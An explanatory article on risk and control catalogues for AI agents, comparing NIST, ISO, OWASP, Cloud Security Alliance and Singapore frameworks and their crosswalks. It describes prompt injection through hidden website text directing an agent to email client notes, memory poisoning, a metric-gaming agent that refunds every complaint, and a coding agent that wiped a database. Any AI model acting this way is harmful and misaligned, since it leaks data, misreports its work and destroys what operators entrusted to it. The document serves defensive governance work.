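# Control catalogues in the risk governance of AI agents, and their limits

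## What a control catalogue is and why AI agents prompted new ones

A control catalogue is a published list of risks and of the technical or organisational measures, called controls, meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Its publisher usually numbers the entries and links each risk to the relevant controls, so that developers and auditors can refer to the same entry. Information security practitioners have used such lists for two decades. Since 2025, governments, standards bodies and companies have been writing new catalogues for AI agents or adapting old ones, and using them to decide which agents may be deployed and under what conditions.

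An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human direction. A chatbot built on the same model returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which introduced Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, divides an agent into a language model, instructions, tools and memory. Tools let the model act on outside systems, such as a database or a mail account. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. Permissions determine which tools and data each agent can access.

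Suppose a conference organiser runs an agent of this kind, and a member of staff asks it to compare three venues for a client. The agent searches the web, reads the venues' pages, looks up its stored notes on the client, writes a comparison and emails it from the company's account. A chatbot could have drafted the same email, but the agent can go from one step to the next without anyone checking its work, so a price it misreads early on can reach the client as an offer. *About the ARC Framework*, from GovTech Singapore, the government technology agency where two of the paper's three authors work, describes this as a larger "blast radius" than that of simpler chatbots.

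### The vocabulary

A risk is a possible harm, measured by its severity and likelihood. A failure mode is the way the system goes wrong and causes the harm. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three failure modes, and the conference agent could leak the company's client notes through any of them. The model could perform badly and paste the notes into the wrong email (agent failure), an outsider could trick it into sending them (external manipulation), or the mail tool could have a fault that copies messages to the wrong mailbox (tool or resource malfunction). Distinguishing failure modes from harms is useful because a measure that stops the outsider may do nothing about the faulty tool, even though the harm is the same.

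Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the resulting impact, in this case the data breach. Safety engineers more often use it for the dangerous condition that comes before the harm, so "harm" is a clearer word for the outcome.

If the company restricts the mail tool to an approved list of clients and colleagues, that restriction is a control. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Here, the agent can still send one client's notes to another client, or a false price to the right one. Assurance means grounds, which others can check, for believing that the system is acceptably safe. Test records showing that the mail tool refused unlisted addresses would be such grounds, at least for that control.

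### Prompt injection

The most obvious threat to the conference agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, the owner of a venue's website, or someone who has broken into it, could add white text on a white background telling the agent to email its client notes to an outside address. When the agent fetches the page, the hidden text enters the prompt alongside the company's instructions, and the model may respond by calling the mail tool. This form of the attack is called indirect because the attacker never accesses the company's systems.

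In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from ever interpreting the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the company's instructions from the venue's page. Filters for known phrases help little, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

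David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that organisations should treat it as a residual risk. The conclusion is tentative because it is based on how current models work, and researchers continue to train models to give their developers' instructions priority. But it holds even if attacks rarely succeed, because once a model can call tools, organisations need to plan for whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

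The resulting advice is to constrain the agent's actions by means that do not depend on the model. One simple rule, which David C takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. A venue's webmaster is not allowed to send mail from the company's account, so an agent that has just read the webmaster's page should not be able to either. The rule is attractive, but this agent's whole job is to read pages and then send mail, so the company would have to divide the work between separate systems or have a person approve each message.

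Catalogue entries that share the same form can list controls that differ greatly in how much protection they give. Parameterised queries come close to preventing SQL injection entirely, provided that developers use them everywhere, while an input filter is a much less complete defence against prompt injection.

### Where the form comes from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first issued its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, in 2005. NIST still revises the catalogue, and issued release 5.2.0 in August 2025, chiefly to improve the security of software updates (NIST, 2025). FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, from the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, lists 1,014 active controls and control enhancements in 20 families, including 131 in the access control family.

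No single system needs all of the controls, so the method of choosing them matters as much as the list. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* explains that its fifth revision moved this method out of the catalogue so that engineers, architects and business owners could each use the controls in their own way. The method is now in a companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. An agency rates how much damage a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability would each do. The highest of the three ratings determines whether the system is low-impact, moderate-impact or high-impact, and each class has its own baseline, a predefined set of controls to start from.

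The agency then tailors the baseline. It may drop controls that do not apply, add others, fill in values that NIST left open, or substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. If the conference company worked this way and its mail software could not restrict recipients, it might have a person release each message instead. NIST expects the organisation to account for every control in the chosen baseline, record the reason for each omission and have a responsible official approve it.

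The baselines also rest on stated assumptions, for instance that the system has several users and sits on a network, and that the organisation has the resources to implement the controls. They do not assume that there are hostile insiders or advanced, persistent attackers. Where these exist, NIST says, the organisation will probably need further controls from the catalogue, even if it has implemented the whole baseline.

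ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, produces a similar record but works in the opposite order. The organisation starts with its own risks, works out which controls it needs, and then compares them with the list in Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing. It records the result in a statement of applicability. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, this statement must name the necessary controls, justify them, state whether the organisation has implemented them, and justify leaving out any control in Annex A.

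The 2022 edition describes Annex A as a list of "possible" controls, a more modest claim than the earlier "comprehensive list". It also merged 56 controls into 24 and added 11 new ones. These changes account for the whole drop from 114 controls to 93 without any cut in substance, so the length of a catalogue is a poor guide to how much it covers.

### Neighbouring kinds of document

Only Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 is a catalogue of controls. The main clauses set requirements for a management system, such as how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk, audits itself and corrects faults. IEC (2022), the standard's co-publisher, states that an organisation claiming conformity may not exclude any requirement in Clauses 4 to 10 but may leave out an Annex A control if it can justify doing so. ISO/IEC 42001 is the corresponding management-system standard for AI, and an outside body can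 certify an organisation against either. Management-system requirements concern how an organisation operates, while a catalogue entry can concern a single tool in one agent, such as whether the mail tool can reach an unlisted address.

Statements of principle are even further from control catalogues. Khoo and colleagues put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act in this group because, they say, both set out overarching principles and guidelines without examining specific technical measures. Their verdict on these two long documents is quick, but the contrast is real, since a developer can agree that an agent should be secure and still not know whether to restrict its mail tool.

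### Why the older lists were not enough

Much of SP 800-53 applies to agents as it stands, since they need access controls and audit logs like any other software. But the conference agent has permission to send mail for good reason, so an injected instruction to send mail breaks no access rule. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone without its privileges induces it to use them on their behalf. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A review of an agent therefore has to cover what the agent might do with its legitimate access, as well as who else might gain access.

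Official guidance has widened in the same way. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on AI agents. According to New Zealand's page on the advice, NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it covers threats and vulnerabilities as well as risks arising from the agents' own behaviour. A law firm summary, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, highlights weaknesses inherited from the language model, a wider attack surface and reduced accountability.

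NIST is extending its existing catalogue, SP 800-53. It plans overlays, which are specialised selections and adaptations of the catalogue's controls, for single agents and for systems of several agents. Progress has been slow. In October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had an annotated outline for predictive AI but no overlay for agents. The name had changed that month, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Organisations that wanted a list written for agents had to look elsewhere or write their own.

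### The case for a list

The alternative to a catalogue is to study each agent separately. Khoo and colleagues accept this as an interim measure but call it "unsustainable in the long run". GovTech Singapore's *Why the ARC Framework?* cites the UK AI Security Institute as favouring controls specific to each application, based on an evaluation of what the system can do in its setting. Such a study can find dangers that no general list contains, but it requires specialists, and a large organisation may have more agents than its specialists can examine.

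A catalogue gives an organisation shared names for failures, so it can see that an incident in one department and a near miss in another were the same kind of failure. Two reviewers working from the same entries are more likely to examine the same things, and a later reviewer can repeat the review after the agent has changed. According to NIST, common foundations in security also allow one organisation to accept another's assessment evidence instead of gathering it again.

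Developers perhaps benefit most from a catalogue. The usual security method is threat modelling, in which a team maps a system's architecture and works out how an attacker might exploit each component. GovTech Singapore calls this onerous for developers without a security background, who would have to enumerate every possible risk for every component. With a catalogue, the developer of the conference agent can start from what it does, which is read the web and send mail, and look up what tends to go wrong with each. Doing this before building the agent also wastes less work than finding out afterwards that the design will not pass.

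The broader argument that shared controls reduce costs is plausible, but it lacks figures. NIST points out that an organisation can spread the expense of a shared control over many systems, and one mail gateway with an approved list could serve ten agents. But NIST speaks only of potential savings. Khoo and colleagues, who are arguing for their own framework, illustrate it with two hypothetical agents and leave empirical validation of its risks and controls to future work. Lower costs would also not make a general list sufficient for a particular system. NIST says that no single set of controls addresses every concern in every situation, which is why it has organisations tailor their baselines.

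### Three meanings of "tier"

Writers on agent governance grade systems, risks and controls, and they are apt to call all of the grades tiers or levels.

NIST classes whole systems as low-impact, moderate-impact or high-impact. The conference agent is a moderate-impact system if a breach of its client notes would do moderate damage and nothing else that could happen to it would do more. Khoo and colleagues instead score single risks, from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood, so the same agent has many scores, perhaps a 4 for the impact of leaked client notes and a 1 for the impact of a clumsy sentence in an email. "Risk tier" can reasonably cover both uses, since the grade determines how strict the requirements are in either case, but readers always need to check whether a tier applies to a system or a risk.

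Controls are also graded, and these grades are better called control levels. Khoo and colleagues use three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 ("cardinal") controls, should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, and are advised to add Level 2 controls when a system is high-risk. A higher control level means a weaker obligation, which can be confusing because a higher impact score means a worse risk. A report that an agent "meets Level 0" means that the mandatory controls are in place, though it may sound like a failure.

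## The main catalogues for AI agents and how they differ

Some of the main catalogues for AI agents list risks, others list controls, and the one from Singapore's government mostly contains advice on good practice. This makes the catalogues hard to compare by length, and the developer of the conference agent would get something different from each.

### OWASP's list of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an open-source community that publishes guidance on software security. It began its work on generative AI with a Top 10 for applications built on language models. In December 2025 it added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

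Each entry is a risk, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a paper from an auditing firm, cites agent goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning as examples. In goal hijacking, an attacker replaces the goal the user set with a different one. Memory poisoning means planting false information in what the agent stores, such as a line in the conference agent's notes saying that a client always prefers one particular venue. The agent could act on that line months later, when the page it came from is long gone.

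According to OWASP's announcement, more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers contributed to the agentic list over more than a year. OWASP revises its lists by issuing new editions. By August 2026 it had issued a 2026 edition of the language-model list but had not replaced the agentic list, which also has 2026 in its title.

No law requires anyone to follow the list, which OWASP (2025) offers as a "clear starting point". That description is fair, because the list is limited to ten risks. The editors can add another only by dropping an entry or merging two, so a risk's absence is weak evidence that it is minor.

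### The Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls

The AI Controls Matrix comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. It lists control objectives, which state what an organisation's controls should achieve. The first version had 243 objectives (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix v1*, 2025). The current version has 247, in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), an article by one of the Alliance's analysts.

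For each objective, the spreadsheet lists the owner, the relevant stage of the system's life and the threats addressed. The Alliance also writes separate guidance for model providers, application providers, providers of orchestrated services, cloud providers and customers. This division of labour is useful to the conference company because it builds on another firm's model. The company can decide who has access to its client notes, though it cannot protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

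Much of the matrix is not about AI because it extends the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services. It includes objectives for physical security, personnel and business continuity, which any company with servers and staff would need. The one entirely new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) presents the accompanying assessment and audit materials as at least as important as the larger number of objectives. Companies adopt the matrix voluntarily and can then publish a self-assessment or seek certification from an outside auditor.

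The Alliance is also preparing an annex as part of its work on agents. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that validation protocols are due in late 2026, followed by pilot assessments and then public registry entries in the second half of 2027. The article, published in May 2026, cites no specific control text for the annex.

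### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the framework as non-binding.

IMDA's advice falls under four headings: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It names five types of harmful outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. An OWASP entry such as memory poisoning describes how an agent goes wrong, whereas most of IMDA's types describe the result, and one poisoned memory could lead to any of the five.

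IMDA also lists and illustrates factors that affect how risky a use of agents is. One is reversibility, and IMDA's example fits the conference agent well. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting but cannot easily take back an email sent to outsiders. Version 1.5 added two factors, the complexity of the system and reliance on agents from outside suppliers, along with case studies of companies applying the framework.

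A second Singaporean document, the Cyber Security Agency's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025), has a narrower scope. It announced a consultation, from October to the end of December 2025, on an addendum giving practical security guidance to owners of agentic AI systems. (The Cloud Security Alliance also uses the initials CSA, which can confuse searches for either organisation's document.) In June 2026, IMDA still cited the addendum as a draft and recommended it for its account of taint tracing, a method of mapping every route by which untrusted data can move through a system.

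### A certification standard and two adaptations

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for certifying a company's agents. Though the standard is voluntary, a customer could insist on a certificate before signing a contract. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count six domains in AIUC-1 and compare it to SOC 2, an established form of audit report on a service company's controls. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 leaves general IT security to SOC 2 and ISO 27001, so it focuses much more on AI than the Alliance's matrix does.

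Other publishers adapt a document that organisations already use. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to matters such as tool use and the chain of responsibility when one agent delegates to another. NIST's overlays for agents, still in preparation, would adapt SP 800-53 in a similar way.

| Catalogue | Edition | Unit of listing | Count, and whose it is | Status |
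|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Risk | 10 risks (OWASP) | Voluntary |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, 2026 | Control objective | 247 objectives (Bregkou, for the publisher) | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Version 1.5, updated June 2026 | Recommended practice | 5 types of outcome and 9 risk factors (counted from the text of IMDA) | Non-binding government guidance |
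| Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI | Draft, October 2025 | Security guidance for system owners | No settled count while in draft | Consultation closed; still a draft in June 2026 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for agents | None issued by October 2026 | Adapted SP 800-53 control | None yet | In preparation |
| AIUC-1 | Q2 2026 version, as Bregkou mapped it | Control | 6 domains (Galdon Clavell and colleagues) | Voluntary certification |

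### What the numbers count

A catalogue's count depends on how its publisher divides the material. IMDA lists nine risk factors, or ten if access to external systems is counted twice, because it appears under both the severity of harm and its likelihood. The Alliance's matrix has 247 control objectives and its accompanying questionnaire has 320 questions, and either figure could be cited as the size of the matrix.

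Third parties divide the entries differently again. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches SP 800-53 controls with entries in an earlier version of the matrix. In that table, one SP 800-53 control, on managing user accounts, corresponds to 11 of the Alliance's objectives. The SP 800-53 control may contain many requirements under one number, so this ratio does not measure how thoroughly each catalogue covers accounts. LatticeFlow AI's *CSA / AI Controls Matrix (AICM)*, an entry in the company's online register of frameworks, describes the matrix as having 243 control objectives but lists its content as "0 Risks" and "0 Controls", presumably because the company had not yet loaded the entries.

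Growth in the number of objectives is equally hard to interpret. The matrix gained only four between versions 1.0 and 1.1, but the Alliance also reworded existing objectives, and those revisions could matter more to a company than the additions.

The taxonomy that Galdon Clavell and colleagues maintain at Eticas has 70 active subcategories of risk. The public version includes only 32 of them, because the firm keeps the other 38 internal until it considers them mature. The firm has also retired 25 subcategories. It widened its entry on leaks of personal data to cover other confidential information and merged a separate entry into it, which shortened the list without reducing its scope, as merging controls did in ISO/IEC 27001.

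Eticas at least has a rule for deciding what counts as one entry. The firm splits a risk in two if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The number of entries therefore roughly matches the number of tests an auditor would have to run, which is more useful to know than the number of headings.

### Prompt injection in three catalogues

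The hidden text on the venue's website contains an instruction for the conference agent to send its client notes to an outside address. On OWASP's list, this attack fits most naturally under agent goal hijacking, since the text gives the agent a new goal, and then under tool misuse once the agent calls the mail tool. Both names describe what goes wrong in the agent, which helps a developer recognise the danger, but recognising it does not by itself meet any requirement.

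The Alliance approaches the same attack from the defender's side. Bregkou lists prompt injection among the threats that the Model Security domain addresses. She also points to AIS-15, an objective in the application and interface security domain, as treating prompt injection "as a positive control", by which she seems to mean a safeguard that an organisation must have in place. The conference company would therefore need to show an assessor such a safeguard, even if nobody had ever attacked its agent. But a control objective states an aim and leaves some choice of means, so a company could try to meet it with only an input filter.

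IMDA treats prompt injection as an old weakness of language models that becomes more serious when the model has tools, because an attacker can then use the agent to extract or alter data. It says that access to the open web makes an attack more likely. It advises restricting the agent's tools and tracing where untrusted data can go.

In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs through chat applications, IMDA prefers that the surrounding system enforce any requirement for human approval, because the agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt or an attacker may bypass it. The conference company's mail software, for example, would hold every message until a member of staff released it, rather than the company relying on a prompt that asks the agent to check first.

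IMDA's advice distinguishes stronger controls from weaker ones, but no company has to follow it. A company seeking certification under the Alliance's scheme must account for its controls, but it may have more freedom to choose a weak one. How specific a catalogue is does not determine how strictly its publisher enforces it, and comparing entry titles would not show either.

### How people build crosswalks

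A crosswalk is a table that maps the entries of one catalogue to those of another. A company that has collected evidence for one catalogue can use it to look up which entries in the other the evidence might also support. To make a crosswalk, an analyst usually takes each entry in the first catalogue, searches the second for entries on the same subject, and labels the relation between them.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues label matches with their entries as exact, close, broad, narrow or related, using terms from a web standard for linking vocabularies. They label NIST's general heading on data privacy a close match for their entry on leaks of personal data. The relevant part of the EU AI Act is a narrow match because it concerns only attacks on confidentiality.

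They rarely label a mapping "exact". Their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten mappings across eight frameworks, nine labelled "close" and one "broad". This is partly because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing, so a risk of discrimination cannot be equivalent to an ISO control that requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment.

The principle is sound, but they apply it inconsistently. They call their entry on leaks of personal data an exact match for AIUC-1's control on preventing such leaks, although by their own reasoning a leak is a harm and preventing it is an activity.

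The Alliance's analysts compare other frameworks with its 247 objectives, judging whether a framework has no gap, a partial gap or a full gap for each one. Bregkou reports that the German government's criteria for AI cloud services have no gap for 85 per cent of the objectives. The figure is 59 per cent for ISO 42001, 28 per cent for AIUC-1, 20 per cent for the EU AI Act and 7 per cent for NIST's AI risk documents.

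These figures measure how much of the Alliance's matrix each framework covers, so a company that has implemented the whole matrix cannot infer from them that it meets 59 per cent of ISO 42001. To find out how much of ISO 42001 the company meets, an analyst would have to check each clause of the standard against the matrix.

The summary ratings also involve judgement. Bregkou rates AIUC-1's alignment as high even though 104 objectives, or 42 per cent, have a full gap. She explains that 97 of these concern general infrastructure that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Of the other 150 objectives, 47 per cent have no gap, 49 per cent a partial gap and 5 per cent a full gap. This makes her rating defensible, but a company that holds only an AIUC-1 certificate would be right to look at the 42 per cent figure.

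Prompt injection is one of the seven remaining full gaps. According to Bregkou, the Q2 2026 version of AIUC-1 had no equivalent of AIS-15. A certified agent may still be protected, because AIUC-1 also requires independent technical testing, and a tester might well try such an attack. A crosswalk records whether matching entries exist, so it may not capture protection from other parts of the scheme.

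### What a match does not establish

Two entries with the same name can differ in strictness. A single entry by Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrates this. They graded a 2023 version of GPT-4 on leaks of personal data, using published results from the DecodingTrust benchmark. The test placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often the model later revealed them. The model revealed none when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51 per cent after one example, and 84 per cent after three.

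On the firm's scale from 0 to 5, a disclosure rate of 51 per cent has a severity of 4, because the top grade begins at 60 per cent. The same rate would score 5 for memorisation, in which a model repeats personal data from its training, because there the top grade begins at 30 per cent. The firm grades memorisation more strictly because a user who types in an address has some awareness of the exposure, while a person whose data was in the training set has none. This reasoning is sensible, although the authors describe the thresholds as a first attempt.

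If one firm can reasonably set two thresholds for one named risk, separate publishers are unlikely to arrive at the same threshold by chance. Many entries have no threshold. Galdon Clavell and colleagues claim that mapping the risk once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". "At the conceptual level" is a large qualification, because the mapping shows assessors where the evidence might be relevant, but each assessor still has to decide whether it is enough.

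Crosswalks also go out of date. Open Security Architecture's table refers to version 1.0.3 of the matrix, so it cannot cover the four objectives added since. Matches also weaken when someone chains crosswalks together. Suppose one crosswalk maps the SP 800-53 control on user accounts to 11 objectives in the matrix, and another maps those objectives to AIUC-1. Each step may be reasonable, yet the original control may have little to do with the AIUC-1 requirement at the end.

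### How thinly existing frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues used their crosswalk to assess how well existing frameworks cover agents. They compared the eight public categories of their taxonomy with 18 frameworks, including laws, technical standards and academic lists. For each category and framework, they recorded whether the best match from any subcategory was close or exact, weaker, or absent. Reviewers at Eticas did the matching by hand and regard the results as tentative. The firm sells AI audits, an interest the authors declare, and could benefit from a finding that official frameworks leave gaps.

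Five of the 18 frameworks have a close match for the category on agents, two have a weaker one and 11 have none. The five are AIUC-1, OWASP's agentic list, the Alliance's Agentic Profile, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, an academic list of 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework have only weaker matches, and ISO 42001 has none. Bias, privacy and security each have close matches in at least ten frameworks.

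Of the 11 frameworks without a match, five have narrow subjects and would not be expected to cover agents. Four of these are engineering standards on transparency, privacy, bias and explainability, and the fifth is a vocabulary for data privacy. The other six are broader, and include ISO 42001, NIST's profile for generative AI and the OECD's AI principles. Environmental impact is covered even less than agents, with close matches in only four frameworks and no weaker matches. The method may also overstate how well the matching frameworks cover agents, because a single close match in one subcategory is enough to mark the whole category as covered.

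The paper attributes the gap to timing. It argues that agents became a common way of using AI within about eighteen months, while laws and standards take years to negotiate, so every binding framework was complete before agents were widespread or just as they emerged. It adds that the only frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later. Its table does not quite support this, since AIR 2024 has a close match. Two recent documents, China's safety framework of September 2025 and the 2026 edition of MIT's risk repository, have no match at all. Timing is surely part of the explanation, but it also matters what each framework's writers set out to cover.

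A law can apply to an agent whether or not the law has a provision written for agents. The EU AI Act, for example, can apply to a hiring agent because the agent makes hiring decisions. The paper's practical conclusion is more modest and seems right: an audit of an agent against the Act or ISO 42001 alone will be partial, so the auditor should also use a list written for agents.

How well ISO 42001 appears to cover AI risks depends on the list it is compared with. Bregkou finds no gap for 59 per cent of the Alliance's objectives and a full gap for only 2 per cent, while Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas find nothing in the standard that matches their category on agents. Both findings can be correct, because Bregkou started from a broad catalogue for cloud AI and the Eticas team started from risks specific to agents.

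## From a listed risk to a required control

A catalogue entry becomes a requirement only when an organisation decides that the risk applies to a particular agent and is serious enough to treat. GovTech Singapore's ARC Framework is a useful example of how to make that decision, because it sets out each step and applies the process to two invented agents. Khoo and colleagues designed it for central governance teams that oversee many agents in one organisation. It has some influence outside GovTech. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, IMDA's framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

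A team using ARC first lists the agent's parts and abilities, then looks up the risks of each in a register. It scores those risks, sets aside any below a threshold, adopts controls for the rest and decides whether it can accept the risk that remains.

### From an agent's parts to a list of risks

ARC divides an agentic system into components, design and capabilities. The components are the language model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents connect to one another, what permissions each has, and how well staff can monitor and trace their actions. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own. The paper lists 13, including planning, web search, official communication, business transactions and running code.

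Khoo and colleagues list capabilities rather than tools because several search services do much the same job, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent do many different things. They argue that separate rules for every tool would be too detailed and soon obsolete. A list of capabilities changes more slowly, and a manager who has never heard of a particular tool can still understand that an agent sends official emails.

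The conference agent plans, converses, searches the web and looks up stored notes on clients. It also sends emails autonomously, which GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* gives as a clear case of the official communication capability. A capability belongs to the whole system even if only one of its agents has it. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* distinguishes baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with a capability, so an agent with fewer capabilities starts with a shorter list of risks.

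Each entry in the register combines one of these elements with a failure mode and at least one hazard, the framework's word for a harmful outcome. Of the paper's nine categories of hazard, four are security hazards, such as data breaches and unauthorised access, and five are safety hazards, such as discriminatory content and danger to users. Prompt injection through a malicious website, for example, combines an element (web search) with a failure mode (external manipulation) and could lead to any of the nine.

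Some entries involve no attacker. GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* describes a customer service agent whose developers measure it by the share of complaints it resolves. The agent starts refunding every complaint without checking any. This is an agent failure, which a filter for malicious input would not prevent.

The 4 components, 3 aspects of design and 13 capabilities make 20 elements, and combining each with 3 failure modes and 9 hazards gives 540 possibilities. The register has 46 entries, partly because some combinations make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the instructions, and partly because a single entry can cover several hazards. For the remaining combinations, Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This keeps speculation out of the register, but it also excludes harms that nobody has yet studied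 or suffered, and there may be quite a few of these because the technology is so new.

A risk can be in the register without a control. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* allows this for novel risks that have no known effective remedy, so that developers at least consider them. The development team then has to decide whether it can accept the risk untreated.

The lookup depends on a correct list of capabilities. If the conference company forgot to declare official communication, the lookup would not return the risk that the agent makes inaccurate promises to clients, so nobody would score it. The governance team is supposed to catch such omissions when it audits what developers declare.

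### Scores and thresholds

The team next scores the impact and likelihood of every applicable risk from 1 to 5. The impact score should reflect the agent's field, what people use it for, how sensitive its data is and how critical the system is. Khoo and colleagues note that an invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in legal work.

Likelihood depends more on the failure mode. An attack that is easy to repeat and requires no access to the company's systems should score higher than one that requires an insider, and good general security can lower the score. Past attacks also affect likelihood, and several of the paper's scores are based on them.

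The impact scale runs from minimal to catastrophic, and the likelihood scale from very rare to very likely. The numbers have no probabilities or sums of money attached, so two teams could mean quite different things by a likelihood of 3.

The organisation then sets a relevance threshold, made up of a minimum score for impact and another for likelihood. It must explicitly treat any risk that reaches both minimums through controls. Lower minimums bring more risks into treatment, which may suit a cautious organisation but not one that wants a short list. The threshold is a policy decision, so two companies can face different requirements for the same agent with the same scores.

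### Three worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents, one for research and one for coding. GovTech Singapore's guidance for developers adds a real example, a fact-checking system that colleagues had built.

| Agent | Applicable risks | Threshold | Relevant risks | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent (hypothetical) | 38 | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | 10 | 17 |
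| Coding agent (hypothetical) | 48 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 | 25 | No figure given |
| Fact checker (built by GovTech) | 35 | "3*3" | 6 | 13 |

The figures for the fact checker are counts of the published entries, with one control that appears twice counted once.

The research agent takes a question from a user, clarifies it, searches the web and writes a report. Its capabilities are planning, conversation and web search. Khoo and colleagues give prompt injection through malicious websites an impact of 4, because someone who manipulates the agent can cause harm beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. They give it a likelihood of 5, because real-world case studies have demonstrated the attack and the attacker needs no access to the system. Both scores are above the company's minimums, so the risk counts as relevant.

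The paper's appendix explains the other scores. Invented content scores 4 and 5 because accuracy is the point of a research agent. Repeating personal data scores only 2 and 3 and is excluded, on the grounds that the agent searches the public internet and can return only what anyone could find there. That reasoning is a little hasty, because gathering scattered public facts about a person into one report can still harm them, and a good research agent would do this better than most people.

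The coding agent, Vibe Coder, lets people without technical training build a web application by describing it. It writes and runs the code, then deploys the application to a staging environment, where software is tested before real users depend on it. It has seven capabilities, and the authors attribute its 25 relevant risks partly to the additional capabilities and partly to the company's lower threshold.

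Deleting or overwriting database tables or files has an impact score of 3. The application never leaves staging, which limits the damage, but losing files and databases would still seriously affect the system's integrity. If the company later let the same agent write to a live database, it would need to rescore the risk.

The likelihood is 4 because of the Replit incident. In July 2025, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that an AI coding tool from Replit had wiped a software company's database. Khoo and colleagues cite the report as evidence that coding agents have failed this way before, but add that such failures are "relatively rare and not easily reproduced".

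A score of 4 out of 5 is odd for a rare event. The incident proves that this kind of failure can happen, but estimating how often it does requires knowing how many times similar agents have worked on databases without deleting anything. The risk would still be relevant at a score of 3, but at 2 the company would not have to adopt any of the controls against it.

For the research agent, raising the threshold would matter much more than lowering it. If its company lowered the minimum likelihood from 4 to 3, as the coding agent's company did, the appendix would show no additional relevant risks. If the company raised the minimum to 5, the five risks with a likelihood of exactly 4 would drop out, leaving four risks.

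### Totals that do not match the register

Readers cannot reproduce the totals for the two hypothetical agents from the paper's own risk register. In the December 2025 version, the register ends at RISK-046, so it contains fewer risks than the 48 listed as applicable to the coding agent. Two of the research agent's ten relevant risks are numbered RISK-053 and RISK-054, which are not in the register. Two others concern operating a computer's screen and using unfamiliar software interfaces, neither of which is among the research agent's declared capabilities.

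The appendix that scores the research agent has only 28 rows and marks nine risks as relevant. Two of the rows cover the same risk, that auditors cannot reconstruct a failure because the system kept no trace of its decisions. One row gives it an impact of 1 and the other an impact of 2. Both scores are below the threshold, so the inconsistency has no effect here.

The register was probably shortened and renumbered after the examples were written. The coding agent is said to have twice as many capability risks as the research agent, which, taken literally, means 20 for the coding agent and 10 for the research agent, on top of 28 baseline risks. The present register has 18 baseline risks, so much of the shortening probably came from cutting those.

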